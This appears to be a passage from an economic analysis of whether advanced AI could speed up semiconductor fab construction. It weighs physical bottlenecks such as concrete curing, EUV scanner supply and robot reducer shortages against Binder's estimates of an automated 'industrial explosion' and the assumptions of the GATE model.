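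### Whether advanced AI would speed up fab building

In GATE, χ and *a* stay the same however capable AI becomes. If very capable AI could help to build fabs and the machines inside them, *a* should fall as AI improves, and forecasts that keep *a* fixed would underestimate AI growth.

Suppose AI could do all the office work in chipmaking ten times as fast as people, including designing fabs, planning their construction, analysing defects and training technicians. A sceptic would reply that the slowest steps are physical. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and ASML's scanners take months to assemble and test. Even a perfect analyst would have to wait for each batch of trial wafers, because nobody can fully simulate how thousands of process steps affect one another. Robots wouldn't help much in a working fab, where machines already move the wafers and people mostly do repairs.

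If office work accounts for 30% of a 36-month project (an invented share), doing it ten times as fast shortens the project to 26 months, and doing it instantly only to 25. A sceptic might therefore accept that AI could raise the growth of advanced capacity from 14% a year to perhaps 18%. After ten years, capacity would be 5.2 times today's level instead of 3.7 times.

This argument is weak in its step from build times to growth rates. As with the imaginary delay industry, fixed build times don't limit growth unless something also limits the number of projects. So the sceptic has to show that the number of tools or skilled workers can't multiply.

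*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI able to do all human cognitive work could also control robots, so the economy could manufacture its own workers. He bases the estimate on 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. In his calculation, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months.

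Even Binder forecasts a slow start. Investors would bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years to double. His forecast would therefore be hard to distinguish from the sceptic's in the first year or two.

Forecasts disagree about labor partly because they consider different jobs. Running a fab takes few people, but building one takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. If each robot worked 8,000 hours a year as productively as a person (a generous assumption), one year's production could supply the labor to build more than 100 fabs a year. The reducer shortage would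 therefore not hold back fab construction, as long as the robots could do the work well enough.

People directed by AI might also work much faster. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. It attributes a doubling to more productive workers, a tripling to better-run organisations and another doubling to more people doing manual work. Fab construction gives some support for a smaller gain. Experience seems to explain part of Taiwan's lead over American builders, and AI might be able to pass that experience on.

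The disagreement about tools is harder to settle. In Binder's tables, an industry can produce at any scale by buying more of the same inputs in the same proportions. One row averages over many kinds of factory, and an American table doesn't show how ASML builds a scanner in the Netherlands. Binder doesn't discuss EUV scanners or yield, which are the sceptic's main examples.

Binder says that even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, growth would hardly slow. If the stock of compute doubles every year, GATE's default settings make the average chip cost about ten times its ordinary price. With an exponent of 2, the average is only about twice the ordinary price. So even GATE's steeper default curve does little to weaken Binder's argument. To challenge it, a sceptic would have to show that there is a hard limit, such as a supply of scanners that no amount of money can raise in time.

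ASML plans to raise its EUV scanner output by 30% in 2027, without any help from AI of the kind Binder describes. That is faster than the sceptic's 18% but far slower than doubling every year. AI that forecast demand earlier might have prevented the shortage of immersion scanners in early 2026, but it's much less clear that AI could have sped up production of ZEISS's lenses once they were late.
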